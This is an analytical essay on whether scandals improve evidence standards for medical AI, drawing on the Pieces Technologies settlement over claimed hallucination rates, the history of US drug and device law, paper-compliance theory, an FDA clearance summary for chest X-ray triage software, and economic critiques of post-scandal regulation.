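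Pieces did not have doctors read everything. According to a company spokesperson quoted by Healthcare Dive, its system picks summaries at random, and a second, "adversarial" AI compares them with the medical record and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries and corrects them. This makes large samples affordable, but it counts only the errors that the second AI notices:

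true rate = confirmed severe errors ÷ (summaries sampled × share of severe errors that the second AI catches)

If the system sampled 300,000 summaries and physicians confirmed two severe errors, the apparent rate would be 1 in 150,000, within the advertised limit. If the second AI caught only half of the errors, the true rate would be 1 in 75,000, which exceeds the limit. The company could estimate the share of errors the AI caught by having physicians read some of the summaries it had passed. But if they read 1,000 and found nothing wrong, they could conclude from the rule of three only that the error rate among those summaries was below 0.3%, 300 times the advertised figure.

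The definition of an error rate matters as much as the count of errors. Somebody has to decide which false statements are severe, and whether to divide by summaries or by individual statements. If a summary holds 20 statements, dividing by statements makes the rate about 20 times lower. The company also has to say whether it counts errors before or after a physician has corrected them. Pieces pointed out that the industry has no standard way to classify the risk of hallucinations in clinical summaries. That is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a standard, but it also means that a hospital could not have known whether Pieces' figure and a competitor's measured the same thing.

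Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton concluded that the error rates Pieces claimed were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product. The inquiry consisted of an interview and extensive written material from the company on its classification system and calculations. Paxton's office did not publish its own estimate of the error rate, so nobody outside Pieces has shown the true rate.

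Texas and Pieces settled in September 2024 through an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a formal promise to the state, and Pieces paid no fine. If the company advertises accuracy figures, it must disclose how it defines and calculated them. It must also tell current and future customers about known harmful or potentially harmful uses of its products, inform its directors and employees of the agreement, and accept monitoring. The agreement did not take the software off the market. It lasts five years, although Pieces could ask Texas to rescind it after one.

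Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it believed its error rate was accurate. It complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the settlement, which it said did not mention the safety of its products or offer evidence of a risk to the public. The company said it signed the settlement to advance a conversation about oversight of clinical AI, which it supports.

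## The view that scandals raise standards

Some people expect failures like these five to improve the evidence for medical AI, and they argue mostly from the history of American drug and device law. Three times in the twentieth century, after a medical product killed or injured people, Congress made manufacturers prove more than before. From 1938 they had to show that a new drug was safe, from 1962 that it worked, and from 1976 that the riskiest medical devices were safe and effective. The device rules that AI companies face in the United States today come from the 1976 law.

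### Sulfanilamide and proof of safety

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. Sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, had a good record as a tablet and a powder. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid version, and its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. A few animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have shown that it was deadly. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats.

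The FDA put almost its entire field force onto the search and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The name "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this product contained none, so the FDA could seize it for its false label. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to do so. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, complained publicly of having to rely on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding".

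A bill to replace the old drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since June 1933. After the deaths, its sponsor, Senator Royal Copeland, introduced a separate measure on new drugs. Congress put a fuller version into the main bill, which President Roosevelt signed on June 25, 1938. According to Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, the maker of a new drug then had to submit full reports of its safety tests, the drug's ingredients and composition, a description of how the company made it, samples, and the proposed label. The government could reject the application if the tests were inadequate or did not show that the drug was safe. If it did nothing for 60 days, the maker could start selling.

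### Thalidomide and proof of effectiveness

The 1938 law did not explicitly require a drug to work. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee came to that problem through hearings on drug prices, which he began in 1959. A former drug company executive told his committee that some products did not work. Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961, but the industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first.

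Thalidomide was a German sedative that companies sold in more than 40 countries, and many women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company asked the FDA for permission to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing the application, thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research and sent the application back before the 60-day review period ended. Merrell complained to her superiors, who backed her. In early 1961 she learned from a British journal that the drug could damage nerves, and she asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy. Late that year doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Thalidomide caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide. About 17 were in the United States, mostly because Merrell had given the unapproved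 drug to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called an investigation.

The American press paid little attention until July 1962. The FDA historian John Swann, interviewed for the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, says that Kefauver and his staff then leaked Kelsey's story to the Washington Post because their bill was struggling. Both houses passed the bill unanimously that October. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012), makers now had to prove effectiveness with adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts, obtain patients' informed consent and report serious side effects. They could no longer start selling just because the FDA had missed a deadline. In practice the evidence requirement came to mean randomised trials, the standard proposed for medical AI in the *Nature Medicine* editorial.

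Thalidomide was unsafe, and the 1938 law was enough for Kelsey to keep it off the American market. The 1962 law's requirement to prove effectiveness came from a complaint raised in Kefauver's hearings, not from the birth defects. People who think scandals raise standards can fairly say that the rule made after one disaster limited the next, but the 1962 law shows that what Congress passes after a scandal depends on what reformers already wanted.

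### The Dalkon Shield and proof for devices

The 1938 law covered medical devices but did not require their makers to prove anything before sale. The FDA could demand proof only by classifying a device as a drug. In 1969 the Supreme Court let it do so for Bacto-Unidisk, a disc that laboratories used to choose antibiotics. The Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI, 2019) calls this broad reading of "drug" unsustainable.

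President Nixon ordered a review led by Theodore Cooper, who ran the federal heart institute. Cooper's committee searched the medical literature and estimated that devices had caused 10,000 injuries in ten years, 731 of them fatal. Most involved artificial heart valves, pacemakers and intrauterine contraceptives, according to a chapter of *The FDA*. The Institute of Medicine's *Legislative History of the Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (2010) explains that the committee's 1970 report proposed sorting devices into three classes by how much regulation each needed.

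Congress had still not passed a device law when the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive that two million American women had used, turned out to be dangerous. On January 28, 1975, the consumer group Public Citizen (1975) told the FDA that the device had been implicated in 14 deaths and 223 pregnancy-related injuries. It asked the agency to declare all such devices drugs so that the FDA could require full safety testing. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the Dalkon Shield the same day. An earlier device bill had run out of time in the House, but President Ford signed its successor on May 28, 1976. It was the first major federal law on devices since 1938, according to Needleman's *The Medical Device Amendments of 1976*.

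The 1976 law adopted the three classes. Makers of the simplest devices had to follow only general rules, such as registering with the FDA. Devices in the middle class were to meet performance standards. Makers of the riskiest devices had to show that the devices were safe and effective before selling them. But the law also created the 510(k) route, which requires only equivalence to an existing device. Nearly all cleared AI devices have used that route, so the 1976 law is the weakest of the three examples for arguments about medical AI.

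### How a disaster becomes a law

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007), a study of the 1938 law, describes a familiar account in which public outcry over a dramatic event pushes politicians to regulate. It contrasts this account with capture theory, which holds that industries bend regulation to their own benefit. The drug and device laws suggest a more specific sequence than the familiar account.

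A disaster makes a hidden failure visible. People had been dying because of the gap in the 1906 law for years before 1937. Campbell pointed to deaths and blindness from dinitrophenol and fatal liver damage from the painkiller cinchophen, but neither drug had led to a new law. Sulfanilamide probably had more effect because the harm was easy to trace, as patients died within weeks from a single product and for the same reason.

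Blame then spreads to those who resisted the rules. Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the 1933 bill, thought its opponents never used their full strength because food, drug and cosmetic companies depend on consumers' goodwill. Defeating a consumer protection law might have hurt them more than it helped. A disaster makes such a victory more damaging, which would explain how a bill with so many opponents in 1961 could pass unanimously in 1962.

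Reformers also need draft legislation. Congress acted eight months after the first sulfanilamide deaths, and within three months of the Washington Post's story on thalidomide, because it already had bills to amend. FDA staff drafted the provisions on thalidomide that Kefauver added to his own. Reformers also drew attention to the dangers themselves. In 1933 the FDA assembled an exhibition of dangerous and fraudulent products that it had no power to stop, which a journalist nicknamed the "Chamber of Horrors". After the sulfanilamide deaths, the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, sent Congress a report that presented the deaths as avoidable and the law as needing change, according to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*.

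The public's role is less certain. The FDA's *Part II*, a history of the 1938 law, says that a public outcry pushed the bill through Congress. Cavers, writing within months of its passage, said that most people knew almost nothing about the bill. In five years, the New York Times had put it on the front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Newspapers and radio had covered the deaths widely, so the pressure may have come more from members of Congress and officials who connected the deaths with the bill than from voters who did.

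Disasters do not always lead to new rules. In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) suggest mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that produced no significant regulatory change. They also point to a major programme against acid rain, which Congress created in 1990 without a crisis. The chapter concludes Balleisen and colleagues' *Policy Shock*, a book about oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. The book found that governments' responses ranged from "cosmetically masking inaction" to tighter standards. It mostly covers crises that led to some change, so it cannot show how often crises do so, and neither can a history built on the laws of 1938, 1962 and 1976.

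### The Drug Efficacy Study

The best evidence that the 1962 law changed practice is the Drug Efficacy Study, a review of the drugs that the FDA had let onto the market between 1938 and 1962 on proof of safety alone. According to the National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study 1966-1969* (2013), the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences for help, and 180 specialists in 30 panels read the makers' submissions, the FDA's files and the medical literature. They judged every claim separately, so a drug could pass for one illness and fail for another.

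*A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) reproduces a 2016 letter to congressional staff that contains the FDA's figures. The panels reviewed about 3,400 products with more than 16,000 claimed uses. By 1984 the FDA had found about 2,225 of the products effective for at least one use. It had not confirmed any use for the other 1,175 or so (35%), although some of those cases were still open. The findings also covered copies and close relatives of the reviewed drugs, which the FDA estimated at five per product, or about 17,000 more.

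Makers of drugs that failed could ask for a hearing, but if the FDA refused, it withdrew approval and they had to stop selling. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (Herder, 2023) recounts that companies challenged the programme in court and the Supreme Court upheld the FDA's procedure. According to the FDA, companies have withdrawn or relabelled thousands of prescription drug items since 1962. These changes came from outside experts comparing the claims for products already in use with the evidence, and no document alone could have produced them.

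The review was also extremely slow. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* records a final decision on a group of hormone tablets on May 27, 2026, and lists five proceedings that are still open. Drugs may stay on sale while their proceedings are open, so some makers have sold products for more than sixty years without the proof of effectiveness that the 1962 law requires.

### Whether the laws were coming anyway

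The main objection to this history is that each law was years in preparation, so the scandal may have settled only the date. The 1938 bill was already four years old when the sulfanilamide deaths began, and Cavers thought there had seldom been reason to doubt that some new law would pass. Kefauver's hearings began before Merrell had even applied to sell thalidomide. The Cooper report came more than four years before the hearing on the Dalkon Shield. (The opposite complaint, in *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, that the two drug laws were "knee-jerk legislation", is hard to square with those dates.)

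The deaths that preceded the 1938 law changed what it said as well as when it passed. The drafters' task in 1933 was to revise the old law within the existing system, in which the FDA mostly acted after a violation, and Cavers judged afterwards that Congress would not have accepted anything more ambitious. None of the earlier bills required proof of safety before sale, and Cavers thought the deaths might well have happened even if Congress had passed one of them. He called the tragedy "directly responsible" for the section that added this requirement. The reformers still lost on other issues, however. Three months after the deaths, the House voted to leave control of drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, whose penalties Cavers thought too weak to deter anyone.

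The reply is weaker for 1962, because the idea of requiring effectiveness came before the thalidomide scandal. But the scandal saved a bill that might otherwise have failed, and Congress changed the bill before passing it. *Orphans in the Market* notes that the final version dropped most of the price-competition measures, which had been much of Kefauver's original purpose. The objection is strongest for 1976. The Cooper report had already proposed the three classes, and the Dalkon Shield scandal may have done little more than get the House to finish its work.

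### What the view predicts for medical AI

If scandals raise standards, the failures of the past decade should have changed what makers of medical AI must prove, not only what they must write down. Regulators or buyers should now ask for external validation before a product reaches patients, and for outcome evidence where a mistake could kill. The change should last after the news coverage stops, and it should reach products already in use, as the Drug Efficacy Study did, including decision support software and laboratory-developed tests that the FDA does not review.

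The history also gives a reason to expect less. People could trace each sulfanilamide death to a bottle. The Michigan researchers counted the patients with sepsis whom Epic's alarm missed, but did not identify anyone who died as a result. It is harder to blame anyone for a failure that shows up only in statistics. Someone who holds this view could therefore expect hospitals and journals to react before Congress does, and a new law to follow only after people can trace deaths to an AI product.

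Timing is another way to test this view. Congress took eight months to act on sulfanilamide, about three months on thalidomide once the story broke, and sixteen months on the Dalkon Shield after the Senate hearing. If regulators, hospitals and investors still ask for no better evidence more than five years after the Michigan study, either the shock was too small to start the process or the process does not work for software as it did for drugs.

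## The view that scandals mainly produce paperwork

People who hold this second view think the new rules that follow a scandal usually change what organisations write down but not what they do. They expect policies, committees and disclosure forms to multiply while makers go on testing their products much as before. This is called paper compliance, which means meeting a requirement in documents without making the change in practice it was meant to bring about. The argument comes from sociologists and accounting scholars who studied schools, hospitals, auditors and courts.

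### Approved forms and daily work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations need outsiders' trust as well as efficiency, which is why they have so many departments, plans and procedures that seem to have little effect on the work. Governments, courts and investors have ideas about what a responsible organisation looks like, and an organisation that fits them gets money and protection from blame whether or not its procedures work. A No Smoking sign, for example, helps protect a firm against a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

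Approved procedures often get in the way of the work, so organisations let their practice depart from them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals and avoid inspecting it closely, since an inspection would reveal the gap. Meyer and Rowan wrote that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. Accreditors and government agencies go along with this because accepting credentials at face value is easier than checking. Meyer and Rowan thought people in such organisations mostly act in good faith and often make things work informally, and they did not consider any of this fraudulent.

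Their theory fits best where quality is hard to see. Buyers can judge a car more easily than a school. A sepsis alarm is also hard to judge, and the Michigan researchers needed data from tens of thousands of hospital stays to find out how well Epic's worked. The 1977 paper offered propositions for others to test but no data.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the growth of auditing in Britain and North America, Michael Power explained how inspection can become part of the problem. An auditor cannot check every transaction, so the auditor checks whether the company has a system for checking them. This method spread from accounts to hospitals and universities. Someone auditing a hospital's use of AI might confirm that a committee meets, approves each product and keeps minutes, and never learn how many of the alarms are false. Power also thought that when auditing fails to prevent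 a scandal, the usual response is more auditing. The book was an interpretation and did not measure these effects. Critics asked why these effects persist, and Power's *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024) points to a later model of how audit trails, the records that organisations keep for checkers, shape the organisations.

The best evidence comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not tell employers how to comply. Employers adopted grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, which their lawyers said would help in court, and judges came to treat these as signs of compliance. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates shape what it requires. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) examined a random sample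 of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment just from the presence of such policies.

In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same opinions and found that employers won much more often when the judge accepted a policy without examining it. For every ten opinions, judges accepted about four policies or procedures unexamined and examined about four others. They found nearly half of those they examined inadequate. The study does not prove that uncritical acceptance caused employees to lose. The unexamined policies may have been better on average, because judges probably look harder when an employee brings evidence of a fault. A judge who had already decided for the employer might also cite its policy as an extra reason.

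### From a broad demand to false assurance

In the sequence these theories describe, legislators respond to a scandal with a broad demand. They can agree that AI should be safe and properly tested more easily than they can agree on a minimum sensitivity, and general wording also covers products that do not exist yet. The organisations that must comply then look for the easiest response that outsiders can see. They can write a validation policy in a few days, whereas a trial can take years and may show that the product does not work.

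Inspectors have many organisations to visit and can confirm in minutes that a document exists and covers the right topics. Checking whether the software works would require patient records and specialists, and a bad result would start a dispute. Patients and journalists see only that the product passed and take that as evidence of safety, so the pressure that led to the demand fades without anyone having lied.

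Paperwork that replaces a real check can do harm, not just waste time. Krieger and colleagues describe *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a harassment case that a New York federal court decided in 2000. The employer's policy told staff to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser, and did not promise to protect them from retaliation. The employee said that she and several coworkers had been too afraid to use it. The judge acknowledged the flaws but still ruled for the employer, partly because of its policy, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

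Hospital managers who see an accuracy figure may skip the silent test that would have shown how the software performs on their own patients. Nurses may then watch a patient less closely because they think the alarm will warn them. Theranos's use of its herpes test clearance gave similar false assurance. The FDA's clearance letters refer makers to a regulation on "misbranding by reference to premarket notification", under which it is misleading to present a 510(k) clearance as official approval.

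### Reading one FDA summary

The Sydney company Annalise-AI makes software that checks chest X-rays for five conditions: a collapsed lung, a more dangerous form of collapsed lung in which pressure builds up in the chest, fluid around the lungs, free air in the abdomen and fractures of the spine. When it finds one, it alerts the hospital's imaging system so that a clinician can see that X-ray sooner. The FDA (2025) cleared this version by the 510(k) route in April 2025 and published the company's eight-page summary of the evidence.

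The FDA's rule for devices that triage medical images broadly requires test results that "demonstrate that the device will provide effective triage", according to the text on FindLaw. As an example of effective triage, it gives clinicians reviewing urgent images sooner. The FDA wrote the rule when it authorised the first such device, not in response to a scandal, so this case shows how makers meet a broad demand but not what a scandal adds.

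Annalise-AI disclosed more than most makers do. It tested the software on 3,252 X-rays from four US hospital network sites, none of which it had used in training, and at least two radiologists labelled each one. The AUROC was between 0.972 and 0.989 for the five conditions, which is real evidence of accuracy on past cases. The company also gave sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds for each condition. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found both figures in only 29% of summaries for AI devices authorised in 2024. Annalise-AI also warned that the software might perform differently on patients lying face down.

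A hospital reading the summary would still not know how many false alarms to expect, because the company did not state how many of the X-rays showed each condition. It had taken them from earlier submissions. Innolitics' *Real-World Evidence*, a list of the data behind FDA submissions, records that the company's original test set for collapsed lungs had 413 positive cases out of 949, or 44%. Among a hospital's everyday chest X-rays the share would be far smaller. At the middle one of the company's five thresholds, sensitivity for a collapsed lung was 95.0% and specificity 94.1%. The formula for positive predictive value then gives:

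| Share of X-rays that show a collapsed lung | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|
| 44% (original test set) | 93% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 1% | 14% |

At 2% prevalence, the software would flag 77 of every 1,000 X-rays for a collapsed lung, and 58 of those alerts would be false. The other four conditions would add more false alerts, and the company did not report what share of X-rays the software flags overall. The software never lowers an X-ray's priority, but moving one patient up the list makes others wait longer, including the one in twenty patients with a collapsed lung whom the software misses.

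The hospital would also not know whether the software works equally well for all its patients. White patients made up 80% to 85% of the test groups, and the company combined Black, Asian and other patients into a single "Other" category and published no separate accuracy figures for them. The Stanford model for the same condition did better for white patients than for Black patients in Boston, and the missing figures could hide a similar gap. The FDA's reviewers see more than the public does, and the rule requires makers to put some subgroup results in the product's labelling, so a customer could ask for them.

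Reusing the test cases also creates a risk of data leakage. According to Innolitics, Annalise-AI's AUROC for spinal fractures was 0.954 on 589 X-rays in an earlier submission. In 2025 it was 0.972. The software may have improved, and there is no sign of leakage, but a reader of the summary cannot rule it out.

The largest gap concerns the rule's main purpose. To show effective triage, the company ran a bench test of the software on 303 X-rays that each showed one of the conditions, and reported a turn-around time of 42.3 seconds. It reported no study of how soon clinicians opened the flagged images, which is the example the rule gives, or of whether patients got treatment earlier. The FDA accepted the timing as equivalent to that of the predicate, an earlier Annalise-AI product. Such evidence is normal for triage products, which makers mainly test by accuracy and time to notification, according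 to RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a chapter on regulation.

The summary's section on test results concludes that the device meets the rule "by providing clinically effective triage for non-contrast brain CT studies", but the product reads chest X-rays. The same sentence appears in a summary for the company's brain scan software, which the FDA (2023) had cleared two years earlier, so somebody probably copied it. Nobody corrected the error before publication, even though the sentence states that the product met its legal requirement. The mistake does not mean that the FDA's reviewers ignored the chest X-ray data.

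### When records expose failure

Defenders of paperwork reply that when a company has to publish a figure, other people can check it. The copied sentence is an example, since anyone can find it. Almarie and colleagues used the same kind of summaries to show how much makers leave out. The Drug Efficacy Study also relied partly on makers' submissions and the FDA's own files.

The reply holds when the record contains a claim that could turn out to be false. Epic gave its customers an AUROC range, so the Michigan researchers could show that the model fell short. Outsiders could not test Pieces' error rate this way because they did not know how the company had counted errors. A statement that a company "follows best practice in validation" is even safer for the company, because no result could contradict it.

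Someone outside the organisation must also be able to compare the record with what happened. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light*, another case that Krieger and colleagues discuss, a woman said her employer had refused her a promotion because of her sex. The company cited its rule against employing relatives. The court found that the promotion would not have broken the rule, and that the company had often not applied it to men whose wives worked there. She won, partly because the court could compare the employer's written rule with its conduct. The employee in *Leopold* also pointed to flaws in a written policy, but her judge did not act on them.

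Holding organisations accountable for results helps. Krieger and colleagues cite research which found that diversity training did little for women and minorities, while agreements with hiring and promotion targets, for which employers were accountable to the government, increased their numbers in management. Meyer and Rowan's account gives reason to doubt that organisations will create useful records unprompted, since they prefer not to collect the figures most likely to reveal failure. Researchers have not settled how often approved forms do some good anyway. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book on civil rights law, lists the conditions under which symbolic structures might be effective as a question for future research.

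Regulators do not always treat formal compliance as proof of competence. Harrison.ai, the company behind Annalise Enterprise, asked the FDA in October 2025 to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review in return for controls that included monitoring after sale. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency refused on April 1, 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the FDA's warning, in its letter, that holding a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes used to develop the device. Edelman's theory would lead one to expect the agency to accept past clearances as proof of competence. But the review that the FDA kept had accepted a bench timing as evidence of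 effective triage.

### Predictions for medical AI

If scandals mainly produce paperwork, the failures of the past decade should have led to more and longer documents about medical AI, with little change in how makers test it. Longer documents alone would not show which view is right, because they would also be expected under the opposing view. In March 2026 the FDA cleared Harrison.ai's software for spotting strokes on brain scans (FDA, 2026). The software's 21-page summary has more cautions than the chest X-ray summary, including that the absence of an alert does not rule out a stroke, but their wording closely follows the cautions on the competitor's product that served as the predicate.

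If scandals mainly produce paperwork, we would expect requirements that a maker can meet by describing a process to spread faster than requirements for external validation or outcome evidence. Published documents would rarely include results that might put off buyers. Hospitals would set up AI committees and collect model cards, which are standard descriptions of a model's purpose, training data, testing and limits, but would seldom turn off a product because of their own tests. Practice would change mainly where a rule specifies a result that outsiders can check and someone loses money or permission to sell if the result is bad. The view would be wrong if external validation and trials had become much more common among products that face no such rule.

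## The view that rules made after scandals cost more than they return

A third group, mostly economists and law scholars, thinks that rules made after a scandal change what companies do for the worse. They argue that the rules keep some useful products from ever appearing and make honest companies spend effort on compliance, and that these harms outweigh the benefit of preventing fraud and error. Their main examples are the 1962 drug law that followed thalidomide and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

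### The burden on honest companies

Fraud was already illegal before each scandal. A jury convicted Holmes under an ordinary wire fraud law. A new duty to test products or file reports therefore falls mainly on companies that would have obeyed the law anyway. A company willing to put Pfizer's logo on its own report could just as easily fake a validation study. Hooper and Henderson, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, add that makers already have strong reasons to be careful. They cite the arthritis drug Vioxx, whose safety problems led to lawsuits that nearly ruined its maker, Merck.

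The burden is also heaviest on small companies, because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) reports a survey of what companies expected to spend to comply with the Act's rules on internal controls, the procedures that guard against theft and false accounts. Companies with revenue above $5 billion expected to pay outside firms $2.9 million each, and those with revenue below $25 million expected to pay $222,200. That is 0.06% of revenue for a company at the $5 billion threshold and 0.9% for one at the $25 million threshold, about fifteen times as much. Only ten small companies answered, and Romano warned that some of the spending might be a one-off.

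### Rules made in a hurry

A rule written in anger after a scandal tends to address only the problem that caused it. If Congress had responded to Epic's sepsis alarm by requiring external validation of every model that predicts disease, the rule would not have covered the error rate that Pieces advertised for its note-writing software.

Romano's criticism of Sarbanes-Oxley goes further, because she thinks several of its rules did not address even the scandal that prompted it. Congress required company audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors and stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited. Reformers had wanted both changes long before Enron, and Romano argues that they used its collapse to pass them. Congress ignored research suggesting that fully independent committees were no better than mostly independent ones, and that consulting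 work did not make audits worse. The Senate added a ban on company loans to executives without any debate. Hooper and Henderson make the same complaint about the 1962 law, in which Congress responded to a safety disaster by adding a test of effectiveness.

Romano proposed letting shareholders vote to opt out of such rules. She also wanted emergency laws to include a sunset clause, which would make Congress reconsider them once the crisis had passed.

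John Coates, a Harvard law professor and former general counsel of the Securities and Exchange Commission, is a leading defender of the Act. Coates (2025), in *Testimony of John C. Coates IV*, told a House subcommittee that it is mainly a disclosure law, since a company may keep weak controls as long as it tells investors. He also argued that existing law was not enough, because fraud and corrected accounts both increased in the decade before Enron, when fraud was already illegal and auditors policed themselves. Congress created a board to inspect the auditors because a ban on fraud does little unless competent people are looking for it.

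Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 studies in *SOX after Ten Years* and agreed with Romano that the direct costs were substantial and fell disproportionately on small companies. But the auditors' board relaxed its requirements in 2007, and most companies in a large official survey said this cut their costs by a quarter or more. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies worth less than $75 million from the most disputed requirement, an outside audit of their controls. So regulators and Congress made some of the corrections that Romano wanted a sunset clause to force.

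Coates and Srinivasan could not say whether the Act had done more good than harm. Audit fees can be read from company accounts, but any frauds the Act prevented cannot be counted. Coates later pointed out that American share listings reached a record in 2021, while the Act was in force. This shows that the Act did not stop companies from going public, but not how many more might have done so without it.

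### Delay and the 1962 drug law

The argument from delay is the most important of the three for medicine. The victims of a harmful product can be identified, but when a regulator holds back a good one, people die of the disease they already had and nobody connects their deaths to the rule. Some products never reach the regulator because the company privately abandons them. One of the two Cato writers has advised drug companies to drop treatments in development for brain cancer and ovarian cancer.

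According to Seidman's 1977 article *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages of paperwork for a new product in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure what the 1962 law had cost. He first estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. His model predicted the yearly number of new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single formula not sold before, from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. Fitted to the years 1948 to 1962, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number was 16, and he attributed the whole difference to the law.

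A fall of that size could still be good for patients if most of the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if makers had been fooling doctors before 1962, doctors would have found out by using the drugs, and sales would have dropped. He therefore compared each new drug's share of prescriptions for its type of medicine one year and four years after launch. He also checked whether experts thought better of the drugs introduced after the law. These are his main results, with the expert ratings worked out as percentages:

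| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities per year | 41.5 | 16.1 |
| Average market share one year after launch | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| Average market share four years after launch | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| Share on Illinois's list of drugs for public assistance patients | 31% | 27% |
| Share on California's list | 43% | 29% |
| Share that the American Medical Association rated unproven or no better value than another drug | 20% | 10% |

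The older drugs kept their market share, so Peltzman concluded that doctors had wasted very little on drugs that did not work. The state lists were no more likely to include drugs that had passed the new test. He estimated that missing drugs cost patients $300 million to $400 million a year and weaker price competition cost them about $50 million. Even on pessimistic assumptions, the savings on useless drugs were much smaller. He compared the net effect to a 5% to 10% tax on all prescription drugs, and thought "an arbitrary marketing quota" would have done about as well.

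#### Challenges to Peltzman

The last row of the table weakens Peltzman's case. The share of doubtful drugs halved in the only one of his tests that used experts' judgements of each drug's effectiveness. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100, which Peltzman considered too often to rely on. He added that even if the law had eliminated the waste entirely, the savings would have been less than the value of the missing drugs. That conclusion depends on his valuing drugs by what people went on paying for them.

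McGuire, Nelson and Spavins published a comment on the study, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975), in the same journal. Seidman explains why sales are a doubtful measure of a drug's value. The doctor chooses the drug but does not pay for it or take it, and relies heavily on what the maker says. Many patients get better anyway, so a doctor learns little about a drug without a large controlled experiment. A useless drug could therefore keep its market share for years.

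Peltzman's own figures suggest that doctors learned, but slowly. The 16 doubtful drugs from before the law lost about 13% of their market share each year. At that rate, they would still have had about half their share after five years.

The Drug Efficacy Study, which was still under way when Peltzman wrote, later found no confirmed use for about a third of the products. This does not flatly contradict Peltzman's result, because he studied only new formulas, while the FDA's review also covered combinations of older drugs, which experts criticised most. But buyers in the old market had clearly not driven out drugs that lacked good evidence.

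The fall in new drugs is harder to dismiss. The thalidomide scandal alone might have made companies more cautious, but Britain had the same scandal. The United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 from 1966 to 1971. The law probably reduced the number of new drugs, though the size of the effect and the value of what patients lost are much less certain. Hooper and Henderson go too far when they suggest that Americans may still have about 60% fewer good new drugs because of the law, since they are applying an estimate for the 1960s half a century later.

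### Who argues this about medical AI

Harrison.ai, a device maker, made this kind of argument when it asked, unsuccessfully, for some radiology AI to be exempt from 510(k) review. Makers of health-record software have had more success. Their trade body, the EHR Association, responded to the Trump administration's 2025 requests for ideas on deregulation, and in December 2025 the health department proposed to cut its certification requirements for such software. Tom Keane, the official in charge, said the plan "removes redundant requirements on health IT developers", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Officials Say HTI-5 Proposal Reduces Complexity for Health IT Developers* (2026). His office estimated that the plan would save $1.53 billion.

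Leigh Burchell, who chairs the EHR Association, called the proposal "a great start" and asked the government to remove further rules that add work "without commensurate value to the market". When the department issued the final rule in October 2026, the EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that the agency had adopted several of its recommendations. The estimated savings are only half of the comparison, because hospitals may also lose information that was useful to them.

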